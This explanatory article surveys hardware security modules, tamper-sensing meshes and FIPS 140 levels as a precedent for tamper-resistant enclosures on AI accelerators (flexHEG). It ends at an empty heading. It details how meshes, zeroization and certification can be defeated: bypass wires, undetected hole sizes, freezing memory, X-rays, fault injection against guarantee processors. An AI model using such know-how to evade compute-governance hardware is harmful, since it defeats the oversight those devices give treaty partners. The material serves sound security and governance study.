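# Hardware security modules and FIPS 140 physical security as a precedent for AI chip enclosures

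## What are hardware security modules, and why are they cited for AI chips?

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated computer that stores and uses cryptographic keys inside a boundary built to resist physical attack. In the 1970s, Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a sealed box for managing bank customers' PINs, and banks then adopted such machines. Laboratories now test HSMs against FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, which has four security levels.

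More recently, AI governance researchers have begun to cite HSMs as a precedent. They want to verify or enforce rules about AI on the accelerator itself, meaning the chip, with its memory and board, that trains and runs AI models. This requires an enclosure that the accelerator's holder cannot open undetected, and HSMs are the obvious model for one.

### A bank, a PIN and a key

In one long-used scheme, a bank computes each card's PIN by encrypting the account number under a secret key and turning part of the result into four digits. Anyone with that key can work out every customer's PIN, yet the bank has to use it all day on computers that programmers, operators and repair engineers can reach. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) recounts how banks came to doubt that ordinary operating systems would ever protect PINs, particularly from the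 banks' own staff, and moved the job to separate hardware.

When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, the machine encrypts it and sends it to the bank. The bank's server cannot read the encrypted PIN, and passes it to the HSM with the account number. The HSM decrypts the typed PIN, computes the correct one and compares the two inside its case, then returns a yes or a no. Neither the key nor the PIN leaves the case in readable form.

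To load the master key into a module, banks split the key into two or three components and give each to a custodian in a different department, so that nobody needs to know the whole key. The early modules that Anderson describes were microcomputers in strong metal cases. They held keys in static RAM, which loses its contents without power, and the makers ran that power through switches on the lid so that opening it erased the keys. After maintenance crews opened the lid to change the batteries, the custodians loaded the keys again.

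### Four kinds of protected device

HSMs are one of several similar kinds of device, which the governance papers sometimes conflate. These devices differ in what a thief would gain and in whether the person holding the device wants it to stay shut.

| Device | What it guards | Who holds it | Who attacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Keys that cover all of a bank's customers | The bank, in its own computer room | Insiders, above all the maintenance engineer |
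| Payment terminal, or PIN entry device | The PIN as the customer types it, the card's data, the terminal's own keys | A shop | Criminals who get hold of a terminal, sometimes with help from staff |
| Smart card or other single security chip | Usually one customer's key | The customer | Thieves, and often the customer |
| Cryptographic coprocessor card | Keys and the program that uses them | The operator of the host server | Anyone who controls that server or can remove the card |

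HSMs and coprocessor cards overlap. The IBM 4758, the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s, was a card for a host computer, and Anderson treats it as an HSM. It was also the first commercial product to pass evaluation at the highest FIPS 140 level. IBM's engineers had sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and they designed the 4758 to resist funded organisations. Anderson finds this classification a bit dated because outsiders can now rent equipment that once set national laboratories apart.

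Tens of thousands of HSMs are in use, compared with billions of single security chips, such as those in smart cards. Each chip is a piece of silicon of 25 square millimetres or less. A thief who breaks one bank card can loot only one account, but pay-television cards often shared a universal key, so a pirate who broke one could make any number of counterfeits. Engineers call an attack a class break if, once developed, it works cheaply on every device of a design.

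Pay-television cards also show what happens when the person holding a device wants its security to fail. A bank wants its HSM to resist attack, but many subscribers would have been happy to see their card's security broken. An AI accelerator subject to rules its owner dislikes would look like a large coprocessor card, but its owner might want to break its security, as pay-television pirates did.

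### Resistance, evidence, response, zeroization

Tamper resistance means being hard to penetrate. By about 2000, makers of the better HSMs achieved it by potting, which means embedding the core of the device in a block of hard, opaque epoxy. Potting slows an attacker down, but someone with a knife and enough patience can scrape the epoxy away and put a probe on a chip.

Tamper evidence means that an intrusion leaves traces an inspector can find later. Couriers once carried paper keys in "tattle-tale containers" for this reason. These containers don't prevent intrusion, so they help only if someone inspects them and can act on what they find.

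Tamper response is what a device does automatically when it senses an intrusion. The lid switches were a crude version, and later devices surround the core with a security mesh, a dense pattern of conducting tracks that raises an alarm if someone cuts it. The device usually responds by immediately erasing its secret keys and other critical data, which is called zeroization. Some military devices go further and keep their memory chips in steel cans with a thermite charge, sized to destroy the chip without letting gas out of the can.

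A single product can combine all of these, and the governance papers do not always distinguish between them. The papers repeatedly use the word "tamper-proof", but none of the devices above is tamper-proof.

### The flexHEG proposal

The AI proposal that relies most on this hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed the original concept. The fullest account of its purpose is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of a three-part report for ARIA, a British government research funder. It starts from the premise that rival states might accept limits on AI development if each could check the other, but that neither would let inspectors see its work in detail. A device inside every accelerator could serve as the trusted third party these states lack. For instance, it could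 confirm that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else.

The guarantee processor, which does the checking, is a small auxiliary chip that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. Ideally, its design is open so that anyone can audit it. It can read the data and instructions that pass in both directions, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about what the accelerator has done. It signs with an attestation key, a secret that a device uses to sign claims about its own identity and state. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large job that lacks a valid licence. Changing the rules would require signatures from enough of the parties that had agreed to them, and a device that missed its regular update, say every three months, would stop working.

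Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of the same report, work through one rule in detail, a cap on the arithmetic operations that go into a model. Each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that has contributed to its data. It attaches the log to whatever it sends, and the receiver compares that log with its own and keeps the higher figure for each entry. The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000, while the log gives the true figure of 3,000.

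A holder who can rewire the board could defeat all of this. They could reset the counter or feed the guarantee processor false readings. On chips without protection against voltage tampering, they could also replace the processor's firmware and disturb the supply voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Worst of all, if they read out the attestation key, they could sign false reports whenever they liked. Good cryptography does not prevent these attacks, because it depends on the key being secret and the checking circuit being the one its designers built.

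The other half of the design is therefore a secure enclosure around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. How strong it has to be depends on whether it is used for verification or enforcement. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification, since a party that tampered with a large number of devices could not expect to escape inspection. Enforcement requires more, because a state that openly breaks an agreement does not care about leaving traces. The enclosure therefore has to disable the accelerator permanently before the intruder reaches the guarantee logic. One option is to blow large numbers of microscopic fuses across the chip.

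AI accelerators differ from HSMs in what makes them worth stealing. A bank's HSM is valuable to a thief for the keys inside it, so erasing them, known as zeroization, removes the reason to steal it. An accelerator is valuable for its computing power, which remains after zeroization unless the designers have made the chip unusable without its keys.

### How the governance papers use the precedent

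The comparison appears in early documents such as *flex HEGs memo* (2024), whose design options include a "FIPS 140-style active mesh" for detecting that someone has opened the chassis. Petrie and Aarne note that secure enclosures have protected cryptographic coprocessors and other chips for decades, and that FIPS 140 certification assesses these physical defences. As of April 2025, they counted four devices with the top rating, level 4, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. They suggest that the same technology could protect accelerators if engineers can adapt it to the hardware's shape and heat.

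The absence of a public break is weaker evidence of security than it may seem. Petrie and Aarne note that the makers publish little about their defences, and outsiders cannot tell how hard anyone has tried to break them. The older 4758 is more informative because Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. They did find sequences of apparently legitimate commands that made its banking software leak PINs and keys. So when Petrie and Aarne add in a footnote that an older IBM coprocessor "was broken", that should not count against the enclosure, though it is a warning about the rest of the device.

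Their conclusion is more cautious than the phrase "for decades" might suggest. They think the best enclosures are very difficult to get past, but that nation-state attackers can probably do it, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. In the first volume, Petrie and colleagues ask for enclosures that could resist even highly motivated states, which the best enclosures probably can't do. Petrie and colleagues also concede that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips, so a FIPS 140 certificate gives the argument only limited support.

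*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a survey of unsolved technical questions, is less optimistic. It describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited, and the 2025 revision keeps that judgement. It also lists the security of existing approaches as an open research question, and identifies cooling and the fast links between chips as problems because both have to cross the enclosure wall.

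These two judgements are more similar than they seem, and they come largely from the same people, so the papers are not independent evidence. Onni Aarne is an author of both, and the survey cites two works for its "limited" verdict, one of which is an earlier report with Aarne as lead author. Proponents and sceptics agree that good enclosures exist and that nobody has shown one working on an accelerator.

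Later work has not overturned either view. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, drew on a workshop with hardware security specialists and still list robust anti-tamper techniques, potentially able to withstand state attackers, among the open challenges. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes technical means for an international pause in AI development, describes flexHEGs as conceptual. Ansari (2026) graded 20 mechanisms by feasibility in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and put flexHEG-based verification in the class "requires R&D", for ideas that are plausible but lack a working prototype. Ansari took the grades from the published literature, which for flexHEGs is mostly the proponents' own report, so the grade adds no new evidence about enclosures.

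However, Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper-evident assurance, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, instead of absolute tamper-proofing. Petrie and Aarne lean the same way in practice: the first project on their roadmap is a tamper-evident enclosure, which they hope could be ready for deployment within one to three years, and they would leave protection against openly hostile states to a separate effort. This standard is much easier to meet, but it makes the HSM a less direct precedent, because the best HSMs are distinguished by their ability to respond to an intrusion without waiting for an inspector. The seals and cameras used to monitor nuclear material would be a closer match, though Petrie and Aarne note that some older seals can apparently be defeated.

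HSMs are evidence that an enclosure can protect itself only if three things are true. First, their enclosures must have withstood skilled attackers who had the device and time to work on it. Second, their certificates must measure that resistance, because a regulator or treaty partner will mostly see the certificate and not the attempts behind it. Third, the result must carry over from a bank's coprocessor card to an AI accelerator, which is larger, far hotter and possibly held by the party that wants to open it.

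## How does a tamper-responding enclosure detect an intrusion and erase its keys?

A skilled attacker with enough time alone with a device will get through its case. In a 1973 lecture, David Boak of the US National Security Agency said that an expert using brute force could get into even the best safes within several minutes. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) reports his estimate and adds that electronics have advanced rapidly since then, while steel has not become correspondingly harder. If nobody is guarding the device, a thicker wall delays the attacker very little, so the device has to destroy its secrets before the attacker reaches them.

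*Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000) compares tamper response to a burglar alarm, but if a thief has taken the HSM to a workshop, there may be no one to respond to an alarm. To erase its keys while unplugged, the device needs a sensor that covers every direction of approach, a circuit that monitors the sensor, a memory that loses its contents quickly, and a battery.

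### The layers of the IBM 4758

The IBM 4758, the coprocessor card that Anderson and his students failed to break into, is also one of the best documented. *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor* (Weingart, 1999), written by a member of the team that built the card, includes a cutaway drawing. At the centre is a small circuit card with the processor, the encryption hardware, the key memory and the alarm circuit. From the inside out, the layers around this card are an inner cover, a thin membrane that carries the security mesh, potting and a metal shield. A flexible cable for power and data connects the inner card to a base card, which plugs into the host computer.

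The metal stops radio signals from leaking out, since an eavesdropper could use them to work out what the processor is doing. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes aluminium shielding inside the mesh, so that nobody can cut a slot in it to serve as an antenna. Weingart describes an outer metal case that also blocks radio signals. Both descriptions can be right, since the drawing shows a cover on either side of the mesh. A filter on the power supply blocks signals that would otherwise escape along the wires.

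IBM reached this design in steps. In the mid-1980s, its engineers wound loops of thin nichrome wire around a system called µABYSS and set them in epoxy. But an attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy away until the wires showed, then connect a bypass around the stretch they wanted to cut. For the 4753, launched in 1991, the engineers replaced the wire with a membrane printed with conductive ink. The 4758's membrane has four overlapping zigzag patterns of conducting lines on a plastic sheet, which Anderson describes as urethane and Weingart as polyester.

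The potting and the mesh's conductive lines have similar chemistry, so an attacker who cuts into the block has trouble seeing the lines, and a solvent that dissolves the potting is likely to attack them as well. Weingart lists the tools an attacker might try. Milling machines are precise but give the operator little feedback, so they often cut too deep. A metal cutter can also cause a short circuit, as can hot acid, because both conduct electricity. A fine jet of pure water avoids this problem and cuts most materials without getting blunt. An attacker with plenty of time but no money for equipment could use a slow, steady drip instead. Part of the 4758's defense against all of these is mechanical. Its membrane lies unevenly under the hard potting, so anyone cutting down to it will probably go too deep somewhere.

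Not every 4758 had a mesh. In the security policy for Model 2, a public document that describes the card for certification, IBM (2000) lists four models with two grades of physical protection. According to the Model 23 policy, that version's alarm depends mainly on a contact under the cover instead of a conductive mesh. Model 2 and Model 23 share the same newer electronics but have quite different enclosures. Anderson's praise for the hardware is about the version with the mesh.

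The next models were the 4764 and the 4765. IBM says in the 4765's policy that the model builds on the earlier families. The policy draws the security boundary at the outer surface of the protected module, so the board that carries the module is outside it. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, examined a 4765 and pulled apart a piece of the mesh envelope that W. L. Gore made for it and many other products. They found four layers of tracks. Two layers run diagonally and leave gaps. The other two zigzag from side to side, and the tracks of one lie exactly over the gaps in the other. Gore also varied the layout between devices, so that an attacker who had mapped one envelope could not simply reuse the map. The tracks tore when the researchers peeled the layers apart, which seems to be deliberate.

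IBM has since released newer models, but Götte and Scheuermann judged in 2022 that the construction of such enclosures had not changed much in two decades.

### How the mesh raises the alarm

The monitoring circuit passes a small current through the tracks and checks their resistance. If someone cuts a track, the resistance rises sharply, and if a tool bridges two tracks, it falls. The 4758 detects breaks, shorts and smaller changes in conductivity. Thales, a French defence and electronics company, sells a design for such a circuit. According to Thales' product description, *Mesh Sensor*, the circuit detects a change within 100 microseconds and typically draws less than 4 microamps. It has 16 inputs, each with a low and a high alarm threshold.

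A careful attacker will try to keep the resistance the same. Before cutting a track, they can connect a wire from one side of the planned cut to the other, so the current never stops. The wire has almost no resistance, so the total drops by the resistance of the piece it bypasses. Suppose a mesh is a single loop that crosses the device 100 times, with each crossing 10 cm long and 1,000 ohms. Bypassing 1 cm of track removes 100 ohms out of 100,000, so the alarm has to detect a drop of 0.1%. With copper tracks, the drop would be a tiny fraction of an ohm, which is one reason the better meshes use high-resistance ink. Ink is also harder to attach a wire to.

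The layout of the loop also affects how large a signal a short produces. If the wire snakes back and forth, a short between two neighbouring crossings removes at most those two crossings, or 2% of the total. Weingart recommends folding the wire back over itself so that the outgoing half lies beside the returning half. A short between the halves then cuts off everything beyond it, which is half the loop on average.

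Immler and colleagues point out that an attacker could still measure a track and replace it with a resistor of the same value. The circuit would struggle to detect the swap, especially if the device was fully powered off at the time. A module with a working battery is never fully off, so the attacker would have to make the swap without interrupting the current. This is difficult because the tracks are fragile, not because of the electrical measurement alone.

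### How small a hole goes unnoticed?

A mesh that detects only broken tracks will miss a hole that doesn't cut all the way across a track. If the tracks have width *w* and the gaps between them have width *s*, the largest such hole has a diameter just under 2*w* + *s*, or just under 3*w* when tracks and gaps are equally wide. It is centered on a gap and cuts through almost the full width of the track on each side.

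A second layer lets the mesh detect smaller holes if its tracks cover the gaps in the first. Seen from above, the tracks then lie edge to edge, so any hole of diameter 2*w* or more must cut through a track on one of the layers. Immler and colleagues use both rules, and note that the payment card industry's test requirements for terminals refer to tracks of 6 mil (thousandths of an inch), or about 0.15 mm, which gives a hole diameter of 0.3 mm. Their own test cover has gaps but uses finer tracks of 0.1 mm, which gives the same figure.

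Many products have coarser meshes. In *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, a talk he gave as jaseg at a German hacker conference in June 2026, Götte reported on a survey of about 30 devices with meshes. Most of the meshes came from ordinary processes for making rigid or flexible circuit boards, and had features of 0.5 mm or larger. He concludes that silkscreen printing, the cheap process used for keyboard membranes, can produce a mesh that matches or beats those in most devices in use.

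The table applies the two rules to these designs. Where it gives a range for a single track width, the lower figure assumes a second layer covers the gaps.

| Mesh | Track width | Smallest hole certain to cut a track |
|---|---|---|
| Payment industry's figure for terminals | 0.15 mm | 0.3 mm |
| Test cover by Immler and colleagues | 0.1 mm | 0.3 mm |
| Gore envelope | 0.3 to 0.5 mm | 0.6 to 1 mm |
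| Most devices in Götte's survey | 0.5 mm or more | 1 to 1.5 mm, or more |
| HP's Atalla module, a bank HSM | 1 mm | 2 to 3 mm |

For the Gore envelope in the table, Immler and colleagues put the smallest hole that is sure to be detected at around 0.3 mm, because the envelope's track width and spacing are "in the same range". By their own rule, tracks of that width guarantee detection only of holes at least 0.6 mm wide. Under magnification, they also find that the envelope's tracks are about five times wider than those of their own cover, which would make them 0.5 mm. The envelope's two diagonal layers will catch some smaller holes, but not reliably.

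A hole that narrows a track without cutting it raises its resistance only slightly. If a drill leaves a tenth of the width along 0.3 mm of a track that is 1 metre long and 0.3 mm wide, that stretch has ten times its former resistance. But the track has more than 3,000 such stretches, so its total resistance rises by about 0.3%.

A drill 0.3 mm across can reach about 4.5 mm deep, by a rule of thumb that Immler and colleagues cite. Engineers probe circuits with needles whose tips are around a thousandth of a millimetre wide, but one common type has a shaft 0.5 mm thick, which wouldn't fit through a 0.3 mm hole. To open the packaging of a chip inside, an attacker would more plausibly need a hole of 3 to 6 mm, or several small ones. Immler and colleagues therefore think 0.3 mm is a reasonable target for most practical uses. However, they also say that in battery-backed designs an attacker could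 defeat the alarm without attacking a chip, by tampering with tracks on the circuit board, which takes much less room.

A mesh has other weak points besides hole size. Götte groups the weaknesses he found by base material, track material, pattern and how the maker assembles flat sheets into a box. The older literature has examples of most of these. Weingart warned in 2000 that copper tracks on a rigid board are easy to find, because they are evenly spaced, and easy to connect to. The mesh in the Atalla module is a single loop with one input and one output, so HP could not vary the layout between units. Assembly creates a weakness wherever two covers meet a circuit board, because an attacker can get in through the edge of the board unless the designers protect that too.

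Better measurement might make up for a coarse mesh. In *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, Götte and Scheuermann (2025) argue that the best existing monitoring circuits are either imprecise or expensive, and propose one that they say is both precise and inexpensive.

### Erasing the keys

As in the earliest HSMs, the secrets sit in static RAM. The module needs little of it (the newer versions of the 4758 had 32 kilobytes of battery-backed memory), because a key of a few bytes can encrypt any amount of data stored elsewhere. Erasing that key makes the data unreadable.

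When the alarm trips, the 4758 cuts power to the memory and connects the memory's power pin to ground through a crowbar circuit. Grounding the pin drains the remaining charge, which could otherwise preserve the contents for a while. Other circuitry erases the keys in the processor and the encryption hardware.

A device can also overwrite the memory several times, usually with all zeros and then all ones. Weingart notes that government specifications have favoured this method, but he is wary of it because the overwriting circuit needs reliable power while somebody may be destroying the device. Cutting the power to the memory avoids this problem, since the keys are also lost if the attacker disconnects the battery. Physical destruction of the memory is the only method Weingart calls completely reliable, and he says designers reserve it for the most sensitive cases.

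All of these methods must erase the keys before an attacker can stop them, and an attacker with explosives might be fast enough to do so. A shaped charge, which focuses an explosion into a narrow jet, can penetrate at up to 25,000 feet per second (about 7.6 km per second). The jet would travel 76 cm in the 100 microseconds that Thales allows for detection, so it could pass through the whole module before the alarm circuit reacted. If it destroyed the erasing circuit first, Weingart estimates that the attacker would have between a few seconds and a minute to get in and restore power to the memory. He doesn't report that anybody has done this to an HSM.

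### Memory that outlasts its power

Memory tends to keep traces of old data, a property called remanence. This can defeat the enclosure's protection because the keys may remain in memory even when the alarm works.

Cooling memory is the easiest way to make it keep its contents after the power is cut. According to Anderson, engineers realised by the 1980s that static RAM can hold its contents without power for several seconds below about −20°C, and for minutes at liquid nitrogen temperature. But Weingart says the effect begins just below freezing and can last for hours. An attacker could freeze the module, disconnect it, cut through the mesh, take out the memory chips and power them up again on a test bench. In 2008 Alex Halderman and colleagues used the same effect against ordinary PCs by chilling the memory with freezing spray and restarting the machine with a small program of their own.

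Memory can also retain a key after power is lost if the module has stored it in the same place for years, because the values slowly burn into the cells. Anderson describes one security module in which, after some years of use, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values at power-up. That is enough to recover a key. If up to six bits of a 56-bit key are wrong, an attacker has about 37 million possibilities to check, compared with 72 million billion for a wholly unknown key. A module can easily counter burn-in by regularly inverting or scrambling what it stores, so that no cell holds the same value for long.

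An attacker can use X-rays to fix the memory's contents in place, which can also happen accidentally with age. Neither cutting the power nor overwriting the memory will then erase the contents, so the attacker can break in even if doing so sets off the alarm. Weingart mentions that short pulses of high voltage might have the same effect, but he had not verified it.

Because of remanence, how well the keys are erased depends on the particular memory chips. IBM's engineers tested theirs to check that they lost their data when the circuit cut the power. But Anderson warns that remanence varies unpredictably even within a product line, so the same make of chip bought a year later might fail the test. The chip's manufacturer has no reason to prevent this, since ordinary customers don't mind if memory keeps its data slightly too long after losing power.

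### Sensors for cold, radiation, voltage and light

Because of these attacks, a high-end module has sensors as well as a mesh. A temperature sensor allows it to erase the keys before the memory gets cold enough to retain them, and a radiation sensor allows it to erase them before X-rays imprint them in the memory. Designers can detect radiation with a phototransistor, an ordinary light-sensitive component, with its sensitivity turned up. This measures the strength of the radiation at each moment, but imprinting depends on the total dose, which it doesn't measure. An attacker could therefore use a weak source for a long time and stay below the alarm level. When Weingart was writing, no sensor for the total dose was small, cheap and low-power enough to use. Regularly inverting the data should also help, since it leaves no stable pattern to imprint.

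Light sensors detect an opening in the case that the mesh has missed. Anderson traces them to the second generation of HSMs, which had photocells and tilt switches. A maintenance engineer could still disable these sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next, so makers later moved the batteries and other serviceable parts out of the sealed core.

Voltage sensors detect when the supply voltage is too high or too low, which can make a processor misread its instructions, cause the erasing circuit to fail, or let the memory keep data that it should have lost. Heat makes these problems worse. A chip may be rated for temperature and voltage separately, but not tested when it is slightly too hot and slightly underpowered at once. Weingart's solution is to work out a safe operating envelope for the whole circuit and have the module react whenever conditions leave it. The FIPS 140 standard calls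 this environmental failure protection.

A module should not erase its keys at every voltage drop, because voltage also drops whenever someone turns off the host computer. The 4758 therefore has two sets of limits for voltage and temperature. It resets and waits if either leaves the operating range, but if either reaches the range where damage could occur, it treats this as tampering and erases its keys. A low battery produces a warning, and a failed one counts as tampering.

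### What the battery costs

The mesh, memory and sensors must all keep working when the module is unplugged, and in Weingart's words IBM had to do it all "on a battery budget". The Thales circuit draws 4 microamps, or about 35 milliamp-hours a year, so a common coin cell of a little over 200 milliamp-hours would run it for about six years if it didn't also have to power the memory or any other sensor. The Atalla module used ten batteries, two on its carrier board and eight on an expansion card.

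Replacing the batteries is risky. In a brochure for the 4758, IBM warns customers to follow a documented procedure with a temporary battery holder, because removing the batteries any other way erases the module's secrets and leaves it inoperable. Long storage is also risky because the batteries can run flat. The keys are then lost, and nobody can be sure the enclosure is intact, because tamper detection was off for an unknown period.

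The alarm also makes shipping difficult. The maker has to arm it in the factory, or someone could tamper with the module on the way to the customer. In its policy for the original 4758, IBM describes the module as "tamper-protected for life, from the moment it leaves the factory vault". But an aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C, and the module has to erase its keys well before it reaches that temperature, or an attacker could freeze the memory. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. According to Immler and colleagues, makers typically use priority shipping and pack the modules in insulated boxes with gel packs.

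Cold is the worst cause of false alarms, but Anderson also lists vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference. Making the alarm less sensitive means fewer modules disabled by false alarms but more undetected attacks. Temperature limits can also be tight in normal use. IBM specified the 4765 for operation between 10°C and 35°C, a much narrower range than the chips inside would need by themselves. That range is workable for an HSM in a bank's air-conditioned computer room but would be a serious restriction almost anywhere else.

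The best meshes also need specialised materials and equipment, so a maker may depend on a single supplier. Immler and colleagues warned of this in 2019 and described Gore-type mesh covers and envelopes as once widespread but by then discontinued.

*The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (Obermaier and Immler, 2018) raises the objection that bears most directly on security, which is that running on a battery conflicts with measuring the mesh sensitively. A precise measurement generally takes more power than a simple check against two thresholds, and the thresholds have to be far enough apart to allow for changes in temperature and age. An alarm that draws a few microamps will catch a severed track, but it could easily miss a 0.1% change from a well-made bypass. Obermaier and Immler call the instant response that a battery allows an "intriguing benefit", but they would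 still put more effort into enclosures that need no battery, in which the module derives its key from random manufacturing differences in the enclosure.

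## What does a FIPS 140 level certify about an enclosure?

A bank cannot test an enclosure like the IBM 4758's without destroying it, so most buyers rely on a certificate. The best-known certificates come from FIPS 140, a scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs jointly with the Canadian government. A maker pays an accredited private laboratory to test its product. The laboratory reports to the two governments, which review its report before issuing a certificate. US federal agencies generally have to use certified modules when they protect sensitive but unclassified information with cryptography, so makers have a strong reason to apply.

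The first FIPS 140, from 1982, applied only to equipment using the Data Encryption Standard, an early government cipher. The four levels date from FIPS 140-1, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (1994). A working group of users and vendors designed them for data ranging from low-value administrative data to data that protects lives, and for locations ranging from guarded facilities to completely unprotected ones. NIST replaced FIPS 140-1 with FIPS 140-2 in 2001, and replaced that with FIPS 140-3 in 2019.

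### What each level requires

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), the text of FIPS 140-2, covers 11 areas, including physical security. The table lists the physical requirements for each level, which add to those of the levels below it. FIPS 140-3 keeps the same basic structure.

| Level | Every module | Module with several chips, such as an HSM card | Single chip |
|---|---|---|---|
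| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | Production-grade enclosure, though a card may do without one | Nothing more |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering | Opaque tamper-evident coating or case, with seals or pick-resistant locks on any doors and covers | Opaque tamper-evident coating or case |
| 3 | Circuitry that erases the keys when someone opens a door or cover; vents that block probes | Hard opaque potting, or a strong case that will probably wreck the module if someone breaks in | Hard opaque coating, or a strong case of the same kind |
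| 4 | Protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, or tests showing that they do no harm | An envelope that detects penetration, with circuitry that erases the keys | Hard coating that will probably wreck the chip if someone pries it off or dissolves it |

The most important step for an AI enclosure is from Level 3 to Level 4. At Level 3, the alarm only has to cover doors, removable covers and any other maintenance access. It must erase the keys when someone lifts the lid, but it doesn't have to when someone drills through the wall next to it. A card set in a solid block of epoxy, with no lid or maintenance access, can pass Level 3 with no alarm at all. Anderson says a patient attacker can scrape away this kind of potting with a knife.

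At Level 4, a module with several chips needs an envelope that can sense an intrusion from any direction, like the 4758's mesh. The envelope has to detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding and dissolving, and a circuit has to monitor it for as long as the module holds readable keys. NIST suggests a flexible printed circuit with a winding pattern of conductors, or a package wound with wire, but allows other designs.

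NIST requires the envelope to detect tampering that goes far enough to reach the keys, but does not specify how small a hole it must detect. It describes the chance of detection at Level 4 only as "very high". The same document sets numerical limits for passwords. A random guess must have less than a one in a million chance of success, and all the guesses that fit into a minute must together have less than a one in 100,000 chance. A buyer can therefore work out how well a certified module resists guessing, but not how well it resists a 0.3 mm drill. Two Level 4 meshes could differ several times over in the smallest hole they reliably detect.

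Level 4 also requires the alarm only to erase readable keys and other secrets, not to stop the module from working afterwards. This is enough for a bank's HSM but not for the enforcement version of flexHEG, which needs the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently. A laboratory could award Level 4 without checking for that.

A single chip can reach Level 4 without an envelope, because a hard coating that resists removal is enough. If a maker certified a flexHEG's guarantee processor by itself as a single-chip module, it could truthfully advertise Level 4 without building a mesh. An accelerator with its memory and board would count as a multi-chip module and would need the envelope.

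### What changed in FIPS 140-3

NIST published the full requirements of FIPS 140-2 for free. FIPS 140-3 refers to two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests. NIST modifies both in a series of its own publications. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, readers have to buy the ISO texts for their individual use, although NIST has given away more than 150 copies. This makes it harder for outsiders, including a treaty partner's experts, to check what a certificate means.

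The main physical changes concern attacks through voltage and temperature. FIPS 140-2 required makers to address these attacks only at Level 4, and let them do so in either of two ways. With environmental failure protection, voltage and temperature sensors make the module shut down or erase its keys, as the 4758's sensors do. With environmental failure testing, the module needs no sensors if the laboratory can show through tests, analysis and simulation that abnormal conditions won't compromise it. The tests run from −100°C to +200°C and include reversed voltages.

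AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide to certifying products built on one of the company's chips, explains the new rules. Level 3 modules now need either the protection or the testing. At Level 4, testing is no longer enough, and modules must have the sensors and resist fault induction. Fault induction is an attempt to make a chip misbehave at a chosen moment, such as the voltage attack on a guarantee processor's firmware check.

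FIPS 140-2 put fault induction in an area called "mitigation of other attacks", along with power analysis, in which an attacker works out a key from small changes in a chip's power consumption. NIST had no testable requirements for these attacks at the time. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for the IBM 4770 coprocessor, gives an overall rating of Level 4 but marks this area "N/A". IBM (2023) describes the card as meeting Level 4 in "all applicable areas". So even the highest FIPS 140-2 rating didn't require resistance to power analysis or fault induction.

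FIPS 140-3 has a separate area for non-invasive attacks, such as power analysis, which extract secrets without opening the module. According to a summary of the standard by atsec, the laboratory that tested the 4770, Levels 1 and 2 require makers to document their countermeasures and show that they are effective, and Levels 3 and 4 add testing. These requirements apply only to attacks listed in an annex that each national authority can tailor, so the protection depends partly on what NIST includes in its version.

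### How a laboratory tests a module

Before testing starts, the maker defines the cryptographic boundary, a continuous line around the parts that the certificate will cover. The physical rules apply to everything inside the line and nothing outside it, so drawing it tightly can make certification easier.

The laboratory then follows ISO/IEC 24759, which specifies, for each requirement, what evidence the maker must supply and what the tester must check. In this conformance test, the tester establishes whether a Level 4 module has an envelope and whether it responds to the listed kinds of tampering. FIPS 140-2 does not specify the time, budget or tools of the attacker that a module should withstand. A certificate does not imply that anyone has tried as hard to defeat the module as Anderson and his students tried with the 4758.

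NIST warns in the 2001 standard that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure" and leaves the operator to judge whether the protection is adequate. In a joint certificate document from May 2021, the US and Canadian agencies state that they have not tested the reliability of any listed product and give no warranty (NIST, 2021).

A module gets a separate rating in each area, and its overall level is the lowest of them, so modules with the same overall level can have enclosures with different ratings. Cryptsoft, which hosts a copy of NIST's older records, lists two versions of the IBM 4758 with an overall rating of Level 3. The version from 2000 has a physical security rating of Level 4, the highest, but the software that IBM had added probably lowered its overall rating. The version from 1999 is rated Level 3 for physical security and Level 4 in several other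 areas.

Some makers now put both the overall level and the physical security level in a module's name. Apple has modules in NIST's queue labelled "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. A rule requiring "FIPS 140-3 Level 4" accelerators would guarantee a Level 4 enclosure, but a rule requiring Level 3 could exclude a product that had a lower overall level but a better enclosure than most of the products it admitted.

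### One certificate in detail

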